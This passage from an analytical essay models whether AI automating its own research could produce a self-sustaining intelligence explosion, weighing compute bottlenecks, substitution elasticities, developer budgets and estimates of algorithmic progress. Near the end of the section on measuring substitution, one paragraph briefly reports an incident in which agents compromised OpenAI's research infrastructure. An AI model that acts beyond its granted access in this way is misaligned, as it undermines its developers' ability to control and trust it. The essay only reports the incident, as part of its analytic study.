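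Another way to estimate m avoids self-reports. Older estimates of the trade-off between training a better model and running a weaker one for longer imply that one ECI point is worth 15 to 30 per cent more research inference compute. If companies spend sensibly, the elasticity of research effort to AI labour equals the share of research spending that goes on running AI researchers. On those figures, m could reach 0.15 only if that share were at least a half. At 15 per cent, m would fall just short even if the share were 100 per cent. This bound is loose because companies do not publish the share and the trade-off may be quite different for current models.

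Cunningham and colleagues nevertheless expect that m is rising, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. The 9 per cent figure is an average over more than a year of releases, and the latest models may be adding more per point. They conclude that the loop is not yet self-sustaining, but that it seems to be strengthening and could become self-sustaining in the near future.

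### A sceptic's figure from the same model

The futurist and novelist Ramez Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, uses this model but judges that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. If the calibration's other values stay the same, his estimate implies that AI has multiplied research effort by only 1.3 to 1.6 over those 16 ECI points. The difference between this and a fourfold gain would then come mostly from disagreement about how much of the gain engineers report carries over to the developer's research output.

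Naam argues more broadly that real AI research is harder than benchmarks, that returns are diminishing sharply despite impressive figures, and that keeping up the pace takes exponentially more resources. In September he saw no sign of runaway acceleration. He still expects AI to progress faster than almost any other technology, and he notes that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated it.

Whether returns appear to diminish depends heavily on the choice of axes. ECI flattens quickly when plotted against training compute, because each further 15 points takes ten times as much compute. The same data curve steeply upwards if the vertical axis shows the exponential of ECI. Neither axis is the natural one, because an ECI point has no fixed value to a researcher. AI's contribution to research could therefore be speeding up or slowing down while ECI rises steadily. The condition for self-sustaining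 acceleration doesn't depend on how capability is scaled, because rescaling it changes m and n in opposite directions and leaves their product the same.

The need for exponentially more resources is also weaker evidence than it seems. Even if the return to research is 1, efficiency triples every year only if research effort does too. So far that growth in effort has come from more people and chips, and the dispute is about whether it could come from AI instead.

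### Where the loop can weaken

The condition describes how strong the loop is now, and a shortage of any input would lower one of its terms. If AI can do only some research tasks, human labour becomes the bottleneck and m falls. m also falls if experimental compute is a strong complement to thought, as discussed in the previous section, or if the developer lacks the chips to run enough AI researchers. A shortage of training compute or good data would lower n, because better algorithms would do less to raise capability.

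AI is also likely to improve some algorithms much more than others. Suppose that training a model involves two processes that use equal amounts of compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process ten times as efficient makes training as a whole only 1.8 times as efficient, and no improvement to it can more than double overall efficiency. At first, a 1 per cent gain in the process's efficiency raises overall efficiency by 0.5 per cent, but after the tenfold gain it adds only 0.09 per cent. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt, in which progress accelerates for a time, then stalls until AI starts to help with the other process.

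A low limit on possible improvement has the same effect. If the low-level code that runs a model already uses half of a chip's theoretical capacity, AI can at most double the code's speed. Cunningham and colleagues expect the largest early gains where results are easy to check, such as in making finished models run faster, and smaller gains in designing new network architectures. Rapid improvement in easily checked areas is therefore poor evidence that the whole loop of AI improving AI has become self-sustaining.

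The gains in capability may also be narrow, because the loop only requires AI to get better at improving algorithms. Software, mathematics and other fields with easily checked answers could advance rapidly, while work that depends on judgement or messy real-world data improves much more slowly. Cunningham and colleagues consider such a narrow acceleration more likely in the near term than a broad one, though a narrow system might discover a method, such as a way to learn from far fewer examples, that raises capability everywhere.

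### A slower loop through revenue

Computing power does not stay fixed for long when AI earns money, because a more capable model brings in revenue and investment that pay for more chips. Those chips raise capability further by allowing developers to do larger training runs and run more experiments and AI researchers. Part of this loop does not require better algorithms, since a developer could train better models with the same methods by using more compute.

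Cunningham and colleagues show that the software loop and the economic loops add together, so acceleration can be self-sustaining even if none of them is strong enough alone. With their value of 6.5 and no contribution from data, the loop through training compute would sustain itself if each ECI point raised the developer's budget for chips by more than about 15 per cent. That may be achievable, as AI companies' revenue has been growing about threefold a year. However, investors have financed most of the spending so far, and it is unclear how closely their expectations follow capability.

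The speed of construction also limits this loop. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026, and spending that grows faster than the economy must eventually slow. Forethought argues that loops through chip design and chip production could still produce an intelligence explosion if the software loop proved too weak, and considers it very likely that all three together would eventually accelerate. On that view, fixed computing power would delay the acceleration and make it easier to anticipate, but would not prevent it.

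### Estimating the return to software research

Eth and Davidson's central estimate for image recognition is that each doubling of research effort went with 1.4 doublings of training efficiency. The corresponding figures are 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for the data efficiency of reinforcement learning and 3.5 for programs that solve logical puzzles. Eth and Davidson think techniques applied after the main training run, which multiply the gains from better training, might as much as double the return, and that counting new capabilities as well as savings in compute might double it again. After these adjustments, their best guess for the return is between 1 and 4.

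Much of the argument relies on those central figures, which are weak evidence. They come from a 2024 survey of estimation methods by Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho. The range for image recognition is 0.8 to 2.4, which is compatible with both fizzling and acceleration. The chess estimate has a standard error of 0.15, so it too is compatible with a return slightly above 1. The survey's measure of research effort in image recognition is the number of people who had published on both computer vision and deep learning. This counts a student and a leading researcher equally and omits the chips they used. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, which Ho co-wrote, attributes much of the disagreement among experts to flawed data and models of this kind.

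Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden make a longer series of adjustments in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*. They count software as having doubled when an improvement helps research as much as doubling the number of AI researchers would, so their return combines all three terms of Cunningham and colleagues' condition. It is comparable with the product of 0.56 above, except that it applies to a developer whose AI already does all the cognitive labour.

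| Adjustment | Return afterwards |
|---|---|
| Estimate for image recognition | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also makes AI more capable | 2.8 |
| Fine-tuning, tools and other gains after training | 4 |
| Experimental compute stops growing | 3 |
| No larger scales of hardware left to explore | 1.7 |
| Easy improvements used up by 2030 | 1.2 |

Davidson and Houlden's upward adjustment for capability has some independent support. They treat a doubling of training efficiency as worth two doublings of the number of AI researchers, and Cunningham and colleagues' figures imply that it is worth between one and two.

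The adjustment for experimental compute is the most disputable. It lowers the return by only a quarter because it relies on Davidson's argument that the number of near-frontier experiments has not been growing anyway. Ho and Whitfill's figure of one third for labour's elasticity would lower the return by two thirds instead. The remaining adjustments would then bring it to about 0.5, and progress would fizzle. The result can therefore reverse depending on which experiments count, a question the previous section left open.

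### Three years of progress in one

Davidson and Houlden then simulate what happens after AI takes over all research at a developer. They define full automation as replacing each human researcher with 30 equally able AI systems that think 30 times as fast, a 900-fold increase in cognitive labour. The stock of chips stays constant, no one pauses for safety checks, and half of recent AI progress counts as software progress. The simulation draws four numbers at random from ranges that they chose:

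| | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| Return to research | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance to the limits of software, in years of recent progress | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| Gain from parallel labour (doublings of pace per doubling of labour) | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The return falls steadily to zero as software approaches its limits. Davidson and Houlden place those limits by estimating how much less efficiently the first such AI would learn than a person does, and how far human learning is from the best possible. They acknowledge that these estimates involve a lot of guesswork.

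Software alone delivers more than three years of overall AI progress within one year in about 60 per cent of runs, and more than ten years in about 20 per cent. Results hardly change when the model includes the time needed to retrain AI systems. If AI's help builds up gradually instead of arriving all at once, the chance of ten years' progress in one year rises to about 32 per cent, though that version also uses more favourable values for the return and the limits.

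Feedback contributes less to the one-year results than it appears to. Since software accounts for half of progress, fitting three years of overall progress into one year requires software to advance six times as fast as before. Even without feedback, the range for the initial speed-up gives a 60 per cent chance that it is at least sixfold, and a 17 per cent chance that it reaches the 20-fold needed for ten years of progress. A model in which research jumped to a new speed and stayed there would produce almost the same one-year figures. In the simulation, runs that slow down roughly cancel out runs that speed up. Feedback matters more over short periods. About 40 per cent of runs fit three years of progress into four months, roughly twice as many as would at a constant pace.

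At the median values, the feedback is very mild. With a return of 1.2, software would have to double about 20 times before the pace of progress doubled, and the return would fall below 1 well before that.

Much therefore depends on the initial speed-up, which is estimated partly from small surveys of researchers and partly from a Cobb–Douglas calculation. Davidson and Houlden estimate that having 30 times as many researchers would speed up software progress 2.8 times, and that thinking 30 times as fast would multiply this by 5.5, for a total of about 15. They chose a median of 8 to be conservative. If ρ is instead −0.4, as in Epoch's argument, the same labour and allowance for duplicated work would give a speed-up of only about 4.3. If that speed-up then stayed constant, software would deliver a little over two years of progress in one year. This would be a large change, but well short of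 what most people mean by an explosion.

### Waiting for training runs

Generating ideas faster may help little if each new model takes three months to train. Eth and Davidson answer that better algorithms also reduce the computation needed for training, so a developer can use some of the gains to shorten its training runs. If efficiency doubles, the developer can train an equally capable model in half the time on the same chips, provided the work can run in fewer consecutive steps.

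Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) calculates how much retraining would slow the acceleration of AI research. Suppose that software must double five times before the pace of research doubles. A developer that also wants to halve its training time needs one more doubling, so the pace of the whole cycle doubles after six. The acceleration takes about 20 per cent longer but does not stop. If one doubling would otherwise have been enough, retraining raises the number to two, so the most extreme scenarios slow down the most.

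That calculation assumes that training runs have been getting shorter for some time before full automation. The same note simulates a sudden start, in which algorithms are already improving about ten times as fast as today but the latest training run still took 100 days. The table shows how many months pass before software in the model becomes infinitely good, a crude measure of how long the acceleration lasts.

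| Software doublings before the pace doubles | Without retraining | With retraining, 100-day first run | With retraining, 30-day first run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 27 | 16 |
| 3 | 5 | 16 | 10 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.2 |

Retraining thus makes the process roughly two to three and a half times longer, depending mostly on how long training runs take at the start. If the first run takes 100 days, the explosion finishes within ten months only with very extreme parameter values. Developers can avoid part of the delay by reducing the computing power a finished model needs to run, or by improving it with fine-tuning and better tools, instead of training a new one.

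Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* shows that growth can approach infinity at a finite date only if the time taken by each cycle of AI improving AI shrinks rapidly towards zero. This can't happen if training, testing or moving data between chips gives each cycle a minimum length. Progress could still be faster than exponential, since each cycle might bring a larger proportional gain than the last. Training time is therefore a good reason to doubt that an explosion would last only days, but a much weaker reason to doubt that progress would accelerate over a year or two.

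### A fixed population of AI researchers

In the Jones model, enough weak researchers can always replace one strong researcher. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, by Karthik Tadepalli, illustrates the problem with this assumption by noting that it implies some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. The paper therefore separates two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much work on those tasks it can do with a given amount of research inference compute.

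Self-sustaining acceleration requires improvements in both efficiency and capability. If only efficiency improves, progress is limited by how fast people can do the tasks that AI cannot. If only capability improves, the chips can still run only the same number of AI researchers, who have to cover more and more tasks. Improvements in efficiency act like population growth, so this model shows a shortage of chips for AI labour most clearly.

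Each kind of progress has its own return, and both returns must exceed 1. Tadepalli calculates the return for efficiency by dividing the growth rate of output per unit of compute (0.92 a year in continuous terms) by the growth rate of research staff (0.86). The result is 1.07, barely above the threshold.

Estimating the return for capability takes more steps, because no one has a full list of research tasks that records which ones AI can do. Tadepalli uses METR's time horizon, which is the length of task that an AI system completes with a 50 per cent success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. This horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli attributes 46 per cent of the growth to software rather than compute. Long tasks are rarer than short ones, and Tadepalli estimates from the distribution of task lengths in METR's tests that each doubling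 of the horizon automates about 60 per cent of the work that people still have to do. Because the tasks are complements and human work is the bottleneck, reducing that work speeds up research more than proportionally. Tadepalli estimates the return at 3.45, well above the threshold, though it could be as low as 0.60.

Tadepalli varied all the inputs over their plausible ranges in 200,000 simulated cases, and both returns exceeded 1 in 49 per cent of them. Tadepalli points out that this figure summarises how far the inputs disagree and is not the probability of an explosion. Efficiency had the lower return in 80 per cent of cases. Uncertainty about efficiency's growth rate alone accounted for 45 per cent of the uncertainty in the outcome. None of the fifth of cases with the slowest efficiency growth produced an explosion, compared with 85 per cent of the fifth with the fastest.

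Some of the data don't match well. For example, the main estimate of efficiency growth covers April 2024 to November 2025, while the estimate of growth in research staff mostly covers the period since late 2022. The model also never reaches full automation, because some share of tasks always remains for people. AI that chose experiments better than any human could would count only as a more efficient way of doing the same task, so the model cannot represent an explosion driven by superhuman research taste.

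The model leaves out every use of chips except running AI researchers, which is its largest omission for judging whether compute is the binding constraint. If thought and experiments contributed equally to research, and better software did not increase the number of useful experiments the chips could run, the return for efficiency would fall by about half, from 1.07 to a little over 0.5. If better software increased that number in proportion, the return would stay close to 1.07.

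## What developers' spending and staffing show

How AI companies divide their spending between chips and people is indirect evidence of what limits their research, because a company has no reason to keep buying chips if spending the same money on researchers would bring faster progress.

### From shares of spending to elasticities

If an extra million dollars spent on chips would speed up a developer's research more than an extra million spent on staff, the developer should move money from staff to chips until the last dollar spent on each brings the same gain. A developer that then spends twice as much on chips as on staff should gain twice as much from 1 per cent more chips as from 1 per cent more staff, because the extra chips cost twice as much. Cunningham and colleagues show that if doubling every input also doubles research effort, each input's elasticity equals its share of spending.

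*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* uses this argument to estimate compute's elasticity at two thirds. In 2024 OpenAI spent about $700 million on salaries and $1 billion on research compute, which puts compute's share at 59 per cent. A fuller calculation, which counts only research staff but includes their equity and a broader range of R&D spending, gives about 75 per cent. Ho and Whitfill averaged the two shares.

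The argument fails if developers misjudge what their inputs are worth. Even then, as Cunningham and colleagues note, spending shows what a company believes about its inputs, and its managers see results that outsiders don't. Prices are a more difficult problem, because the argument depends on the cost of the next chip or researcher, while company accounts mix old contracts with new ones. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that the hourly price of AI chips rose by about 30 per cent in the early months of 2026, and that Anthropic agreed to pay a competitor, xAI, up to $15 billion a year for data-centre capacity, possibly at a large premium. A company that pays such a premium is probably shorter of chips than its average costs suggest. Salaries can also understate what researchers are worth to a company, if it wants more good ones at the going salary but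 can't find or train them fast enough.

### How developers divide their R&D compute

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024, and that only about a tenth went to the final training runs of models it released. The rest paid for trial runs, synthetic data, basic research and unreleased models. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) gives similar estimates for two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, which disclosed their spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026.

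| Developer | Period of spending | R&D compute spending | Share on final training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

Denain and Wu matched a period of each company's spending with the models released about three months later. They estimated the computation each final run needed and converted it into dollars, using a range of plausible chip prices and utilisation rates. The MiniMax figure depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, which makes up about 40 per cent of the company's estimated training cost and could have cost anything from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, the MiniMax figure falls to about 12 per cent. All three figures measure spending. Experiments probably account for a smaller share of computation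 than of spending, because chips sit idle more often between trials and during debugging than in a final run.

Developers thus spend far more compute on finding out what works than on applying it. This could mean that they can't easily replace experiments with thought, but it also means that better thought could save a lot of compute. If OpenAI had halved the compute it used outside final runs in 2024, it could have used the savings to make those runs more than five times as large. Companies that can copy the leaders should need fewer experiments. MiniMax's higher share of compute spent on final runs fits that prediction, but Z.ai's share does not. Denain and Wu consider three companies too few to settle the question.

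The split of compute between final training runs and other development work can change quickly. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't*, GPT-5's final run took less compute than GPT-4.5's, but developing GPT-5 probably took more overall. OpenAI's spending on R&D compute was then on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025.

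The elasticities also depend on how a company classifies its compute. OpenAI's reported budget for 2024 put three times as much compute spending under training as under research, so much of what Epoch AI treats as experimentation must have been classed there as training. If all $4.5 billion of compute spending outside final training runs counts as research, compute makes up 87 per cent of the combined total with the $700 million in salaries. Labour's elasticity is then 0.13, compared with 0.41 if research compute cost only $1 billion. Including equity in pay would raise the lower figure, but the range is wide enough to affect any forecast of what more labour could do.

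None of these estimates shows how much compute goes to running AI systems that do research. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026), the July announcement of a family of models, reported a 100-fold rise over six months in coding agents' share of research compute, but not the starting share. The starting share can't have been above 1 per cent, because a 100-fold rise would then have taken it past 100 per cent. A rise from 0.01 to 1 per cent would mean that coding agents still take few chips from experiments, while a rise from 0.3 to 30 per cent would mean that they now compete seriously with experiments for chips.

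OpenAI's other usage figures don't resolve this. Over the same six months, the company's internal use of agents, measured in tokens (the pieces of text that models read and write), rose about 22-fold. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that median use among research staff was 56 times higher in June 2026 than in November 2025. The 100-fold figure may be larger because agents moved to models that need more compute per token, or because it covers different users. If OpenAI allocates its chips sensibly, AI labour's elasticity must have risen steeply, though from an unknown level. OpenAI cautions that adoption figures alone don't measure research progress.

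### Opposite answers from the same budgets

A company's budget in a single year can give an estimate of today's elasticities, but not of σ, the elasticity of substitution. For that, economists need to see how the mix of inputs changes when prices change. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* applies this method to OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu collected 27 observations from 2014 to 2024, each covering one company in one year, and estimated the equation

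ln(K/L) = σ × ln(w/r) + constant

Here K is research compute, L is the number of staff, w is the average wage and r is the price of a unit of compute. The constant differs between companies to allow for lasting differences in productivity.

Suppose the price of compute halves relative to salaries. If σ is 0.5, a company will use 1.4 times as much compute per employee, but at half the price, so its spending on compute will fall relative to salaries. If σ is 2, it will use four times as much compute per employee, and its spending on compute will double relative to salaries. So when an input gets cheaper, the inputs are substitutes if its share of spending rises and complements if that share falls.

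Much of Whitfill and Wu's data is approximate. They took headcounts from PitchBook, a business database that does not separate researchers from other employees. They had reliable wage records for DeepMind and for OpenAI's early years, and filled the gaps with job advertisements and salary websites. For compute prices, they used the rental rates of the chips each company was probably using. They had no record of research compute over time, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, the ratio the press had reported for OpenAI in 2024.

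Their first estimate of σ is 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, which would make compute and labour strong substitutes. The estimate is high because companies spent a growing share of their money on computing even as it became much cheaper relative to wages. If σ is that high, a fixed stock of chips would not cap what extra labour could achieve.

The second version counts near-frontier experiments instead of chips, as Davidson does, by dividing research compute by the compute of the company's final training runs. A constant multiplier allows for the possibility that researchers can learn from smaller trials. The estimate of σ is now −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. The model doesn't allow a negative σ, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, labour and experiments would be perfect complements, and extra researchers, human or artificial, would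 achieve nothing without extra experiments.

The result reverses because near-frontier experiments have become more expensive while computing has become cheaper. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the training compute of notable models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, while Epoch AI estimates that the computing power a dollar spent on chips can buy grows by about 30 per cent a year. An experiment that uses a fixed fraction of the largest run's compute therefore becomes at least three times as expensive every year, far outpacing wages. Measured this way, companies are spending a growing share on something that is getting more expensive, not cheaper as in the first version, and that makes sense only if they can't easily do without it.

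Whitfill and Wu at first leaned towards the second version. They reasoned that if raw compute were the right input, adding the size of training runs to the equation should not have changed the estimate. In the published paper, they weigh this argument against the better data behind the first version and do not choose between the two versions.

Both estimates are shaky. When Whitfill and Wu calculated compute prices differently, the first estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89. That would make the inputs weak complements, although with a standard error of 0.10, σ could easily be 1. Even at 0.89, the maximum speed-up would be more than 300-fold if the inputs are weighted equally. The evidence for strong substitution therefore depends on how one prices compute, but most of the optimistic conclusion holds under either method.

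The second estimate, a σ of zero, is inconsistent with the assumption used to produce it, that research compute is always a third of training compute. Under that assumption, the number of near-frontier experiments never changes. If staff and experiments were perfect complements, as a σ of zero implies, the number of staff would have to stay constant too, but it grew two- to threefold a year at OpenAI and Anthropic between 2022 and 2024. Whitfill and Wu warn that the fixed ratio could make the estimate badly wrong.

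A rough calculation that keeps the fixed ratio gives a less extreme estimate of σ, between 0.5 and 1. It assumes that experiments became three to four times as expensive each year relative to wages, while staff per experiment grew two- to threefold. The range includes the estimates from factories and runs up to the Cobb–Douglas value of 1, so it does little to narrow the debate.

### Objections to the estimates

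Readers of an early version posted online raised several further objections, many of which Whitfill and Wu accepted. One reader doubted that budgets track elasticities at all, and guessed that doubling Anthropic's researchers would multiply its output by 1.5, while doubling its chips would multiply it by only 1.18. Under a Cobb–Douglas function, the company should then spend about 2.5 times as much on researchers as on chips, but the reader estimated that it spent only 0.28 times as much, about a ninth of the predicted ratio. The reply cited OpenAI's 2024 budget as the best available evidence, which gave a ratio of 0.7. If the reader's guesses are right, that still leaves a three- to fourfold gap.

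The same reader suggested several reasons for such a gap:

- Companies get some compute through partnerships, such as Amazon's $4 billion investment in Anthropic, and may not pay the market price for it.
- They pay employees largely in equity, whose value has risen several hundredfold since 2017.
- The main cost of hiring may be the time it takes to train and manage new staff.
- Some chips may be for earning revenue, or for automating research later, and not for research now.

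Whitfill and Wu agreed that bulk discounts and the costs of rapid hiring could bias their estimate, especially if these had changed over time. They suggested including past headcount in the equation as a partial remedy.

Another reader pointed out that the method greatly underestimates compute. It implies that OpenAI's research compute in 2023 and 2024 cost about $30 million, although the company spent at least $1 billion on it in 2024 alone. Whitfill and Wu replied that the error would not affect σ as long as its size was unrelated to the relative price of labour and compute. This seems optimistic, because computing became cheaper relative to wages throughout the period, so an error that grew or shrank steadily over the years would be related to that price. The small sample makes the problem worse. All four companies experienced much the same trend, so the 27 observations contain less information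 than 27 independent ones would.

A third objection was that better algorithms also reduce the compute that experiments need. Whitfill and Wu agreed that if the same advances make both experiments and running AI systems more efficient, their first version understates how much cheaper compute has become. Correcting for this would move an estimate above 1 closer to 1, but not below it. The second version would not change, because the compute needed for final runs would fall at the same rate.

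The most serious limitation for forecasting may be that these data, like the factory estimates, do not distinguish between kinds of labour. Past budgets cannot show how well faster thinking would replace experiments.

### Measuring substitution by experiment

The randomised trials that Ho and Whitfill and Cunningham and colleagues propose would avoid having to infer σ from a shared trend. Suppose that a developer gave some teams a tenth of their usual experimental compute and ten times their usual cognitive labour. With evenly weighted inputs, the CES formula predicts very different results:

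| σ | Output compared with an ordinary team |
|---|---|
| 2.58, Whitfill and Wu's first estimate | 3.5 times |
| 1, Cobb–Douglas | the same |
| 0.71, close to the factory estimates | 0.39 times |
| 0, perfect complements | 0.1 times |

Even a fairly noisy measure of output could distinguish some of these cases. In practice, a tenfold increase in AI labour would increase total cognitive labour less than tenfold, because people would still be doing part of the work.

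The trial's output would be hard to score. Ho and Whitfill note that testing an improvement at full scale requires enough compute for a leading developer's training run. Few organisations could afford that. Teams also share what they learn, so a team with few chips might do well by borrowing results from better-equipped colleagues. The trial would then understate how much the company as a whole depends on compute.

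Cunningham and colleagues suggest surveying research managers, which would be cheaper. The survey could not determine σ, but managers' estimates of the effect of doubling one input would provide a check on the elasticities inferred from budgets. Their estimates of the effect of doubling both inputs would test whether progress also doubles, as the cost-share argument assumes.

There is little sign that developers have run such trials. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues cited only Whitfill and Wu's study as existing evidence on how well labour and experimental compute substitute for each other. They listed surveys and field experiments inside leading companies as future work. Whitfill and Wu also plan randomised trials.

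OpenAI's September account of its research describes an abrupt, unplanned cut in usable compute, though no randomised trial. On 20 July 2026, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, the company shut down a service it used for training, then restored it with tighter restrictions. Compute use for reinforcement learning fell sharply. Researchers also had to rework their methods, so the episode disrupted labour as well as compute. OpenAI did not report how much research output fell.

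## How much past algorithmic progress depended on more compute

Developers have needed less and less compute to train a language model of a given ability, and forecasts of a software intelligence explosion assume that this could continue on a fixed stock of chips. Past progress doesn't directly test that assumption, because developers also used more compute every year. If the growth in compute produced much of the improvement in algorithms, past rates of progress overstate how fast algorithms could improve without it.

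### Crediting software with what compute does not explain

Suppose a model needed 100 units of training compute to reach a certain score last year, and a new model reaches the same score this year with 33. Algorithmic efficiency has then risen threefold. Such direct comparisons are rare because developers usually use efficiency gains to train better models rather than to match old ones with less compute. More often, the new model uses 400 units and beats every earlier score. To compare it with last year's model, researchers fit a scaling law, a formula that predicts performance from the resources used in training. If last year's methods would have needed 1,200 units to match the new model, researchers attribute a factor of four to the increase in compute and the remaining factor of three to better software.

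That remainder includes anything the scaling law doesn't account for, such as better data or a wrong estimate of a company's compute use. The method also usually assumes that the new software saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. Without that assumption, we could infer little about the saving at 100 units from a threefold saving at 400.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, applied this method to about 230 models from 2012 to 2023. They measured performance by loss, the error a model makes in predicting the next piece of text, and started from a scaling law of the form

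loss = floor + a/N^p + b/D^q

N is the number of weights in the model, D is the amount of training text, and the floor is the error that no model could avoid. Training compute is roughly proportional to N times D. To represent better software, Ho and colleagues assumed that each weight and each piece of text counted for more every year, at constant rates that they fitted to the data. They found that the compute needed for a given loss had halved about every eight months (95 per cent confidence interval 4.5 to 14.3 months), so efficiency had nearly tripled each year.

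Extrapolated over nine years, this rate gives a 22,000-fold saving, while training compute grew about a millionfold over the same period. Ho and colleagues warned against taking the extrapolation literally. Their data showed no gain as large as 10,000-fold, and they thought recent improvements might do little for small models. They also tried letting the exponents p and q in the formula change over time, which would make the value of new software depend on scale. These versions fitted nearly as well, so they could not tell from the data whether the value of new software depends on scale.

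### Why the estimates range from 3 to 10 times a year

The 2024 figure covers only pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict text. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), Whitfill, Snodin and Becker estimated progress across the whole training process, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. They measured capability by METR's time horizon at a 50 per cent success rate. They looked at two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members share the same algorithms but differ in training compute. Within these families, 1 per cent more compute was associated with a time horizon about 0.45 per cent longer.

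Between 2019 and 2025 the horizon doubled every seven months, or grew 3.3-fold a year. At a slope of 0.45, that requires effective compute to have grown nearly 14-fold a year. If training compute grew about fourfold a year, software accounted for the remaining factor of 3.5.

In a February 2026 essay for Epoch AI, Anson Ho, a lead author of the 2024 paper, gave a much higher best guess of tenfold a year for the whole process. Ho based this judgement on several newer studies, including one by Aaron Scher with a median of 16-fold and one Ho co-wrote with results from 6-fold to 20-fold, depending on the method.

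| Estimate | Covers | Gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Pretraining | 3 times | 1.5 to 64 times, with updated data |
| Whitfill and colleagues, 2025 | Whole process | 3.5 times | 1.9 to 37 times |
| Ho for Epoch AI, 2026 | Whole process | 10 times | 2 to 50 times (80 per cent interval) |

If research effort triples every year, the return to research would be 1 at the lowest of these estimates and 2.1 at the highest. The choice of estimate could therefore determine whether progress accelerates or slows down in a model of automated research.

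Estimates vary partly because they are very sensitive to the slope of the scaling law. In Whitfill and colleagues' calculation, a slope of 0.6 instead of 0.45 would give less than twofold progress a year, and a slope of 0.35 would give almost eightfold. The result also depends on the period chosen. If the calculation uses the faster doubling of the time horizon since 2023, every 131 days, with compute still growing fourfold a year, it gives about 18-fold progress a year.

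The slope is hard to measure because companies differ in the quality of their software. If small models tend to enter the data only when their software is unusually good, compute looks less useful than it is, and the calculation overstates software's contribution. If the companies with the most chips also have the best algorithms, the error is in the opposite direction. In the essay, Ho concedes that the 2024 paper wrongly assumed equal software quality at all companies on a given date, and cites an argument by Parker Whitfill that the true rate could be as much as nine times slower.

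Other researchers, instead of fitting a full formula, choose a level of capability and track the least compute anyone has used to reach it. This leaves them with only a handful of models and sometimes produces absurd results. For example, OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI released Grok 4. The two performed similarly, but GPT-5 used around a fifth of the compute. At that rate, efficiency would improve more than 200-million-fold in a year.

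Studies can also understate the compute needed to produce small models. In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the output of a larger one, and studies usually count only the small model's compute. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 per cent of the larger model's abilities for about 3 per cent of its training compute, but nobody could have made it without first training the larger model.

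Even Ho finds tenfold a year hard to reconcile with the visible changes developers have made. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so at that rate DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times more efficient, even though the two designs have much in common. Ho suggests that much of the gain may come from better data, and that some algorithmic changes may have become more valuable as training runs grew.

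### Removing the improvements one at a time

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested the second explanation by experiment in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They built a small modern transformer with 3.6 million weights, replaced one component at a time with an alternative, usually an older one, and measured how much more compute the altered model needed to reach the same loss.

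| Component | Modern version and alternative | Compute saved by the modern version |
|---|---|---|
| Normalisation, which keeps the numbers inside the network in a stable range | Before each block of computation, not after | 1.87 times |
| Optimiser, the rule for adjusting the weights | AdamW, not plain gradient descent | 1.67 times |
| Positional encoding, which marks the order of the words | Rotary, not sinusoidal | 1.44 times |
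| Activation function, a formula applied within each layer | SwiGLU, not GeLU | 1.17 times |
| Learning-rate schedule, which sets how large the adjustments are as training proceeds | Three common schedules | Less than 1.05 times |

These gains are small, and they do not multiply as researchers studying algorithmic progress usually assume. When Gundlach and colleagues reverted four of the components together to imitate a 2017 transformer, they expected a 3.55-fold loss of efficiency based on the individual results, but the actual loss was 1.33-fold. They attribute the gap to components working best with others from the same period. Testing components one at a time therefore exaggerates how much each one contributed.

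They also compared the modern transformer with an LSTM, the dominant kind of language model before it. At small scale the transformer needed 7.9 times less compute. They could not test improvements in data, in how text is split into tokens, or in mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the network for each token. Including published estimates for these brings the total gain to about 76-fold, or roughly 1.5-fold a year over 11 years. This is far below the rate needed for a 22,000-fold gain.

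To see whether scale could account for the gap, Gundlach and colleagues trained modern transformers, 2017-style transformers and LSTMs at a range of sizes, up to at most 29 million weights. In each family, the part of the loss above the floor fell as a power of training compute, with an exponent of −0.093 for the modern transformer, −0.089 for the 2017 style and −0.067 for the LSTM. The move from LSTMs to transformers therefore greatly increased how much models benefit from scale, while the components developed after 2017 hardly changed it. The exponents imply that the transformer's advantage over the LSTM roughly doubles each time compute grows tenfold, reaching about 77-fold when extrapolated to the training runs of 2017.

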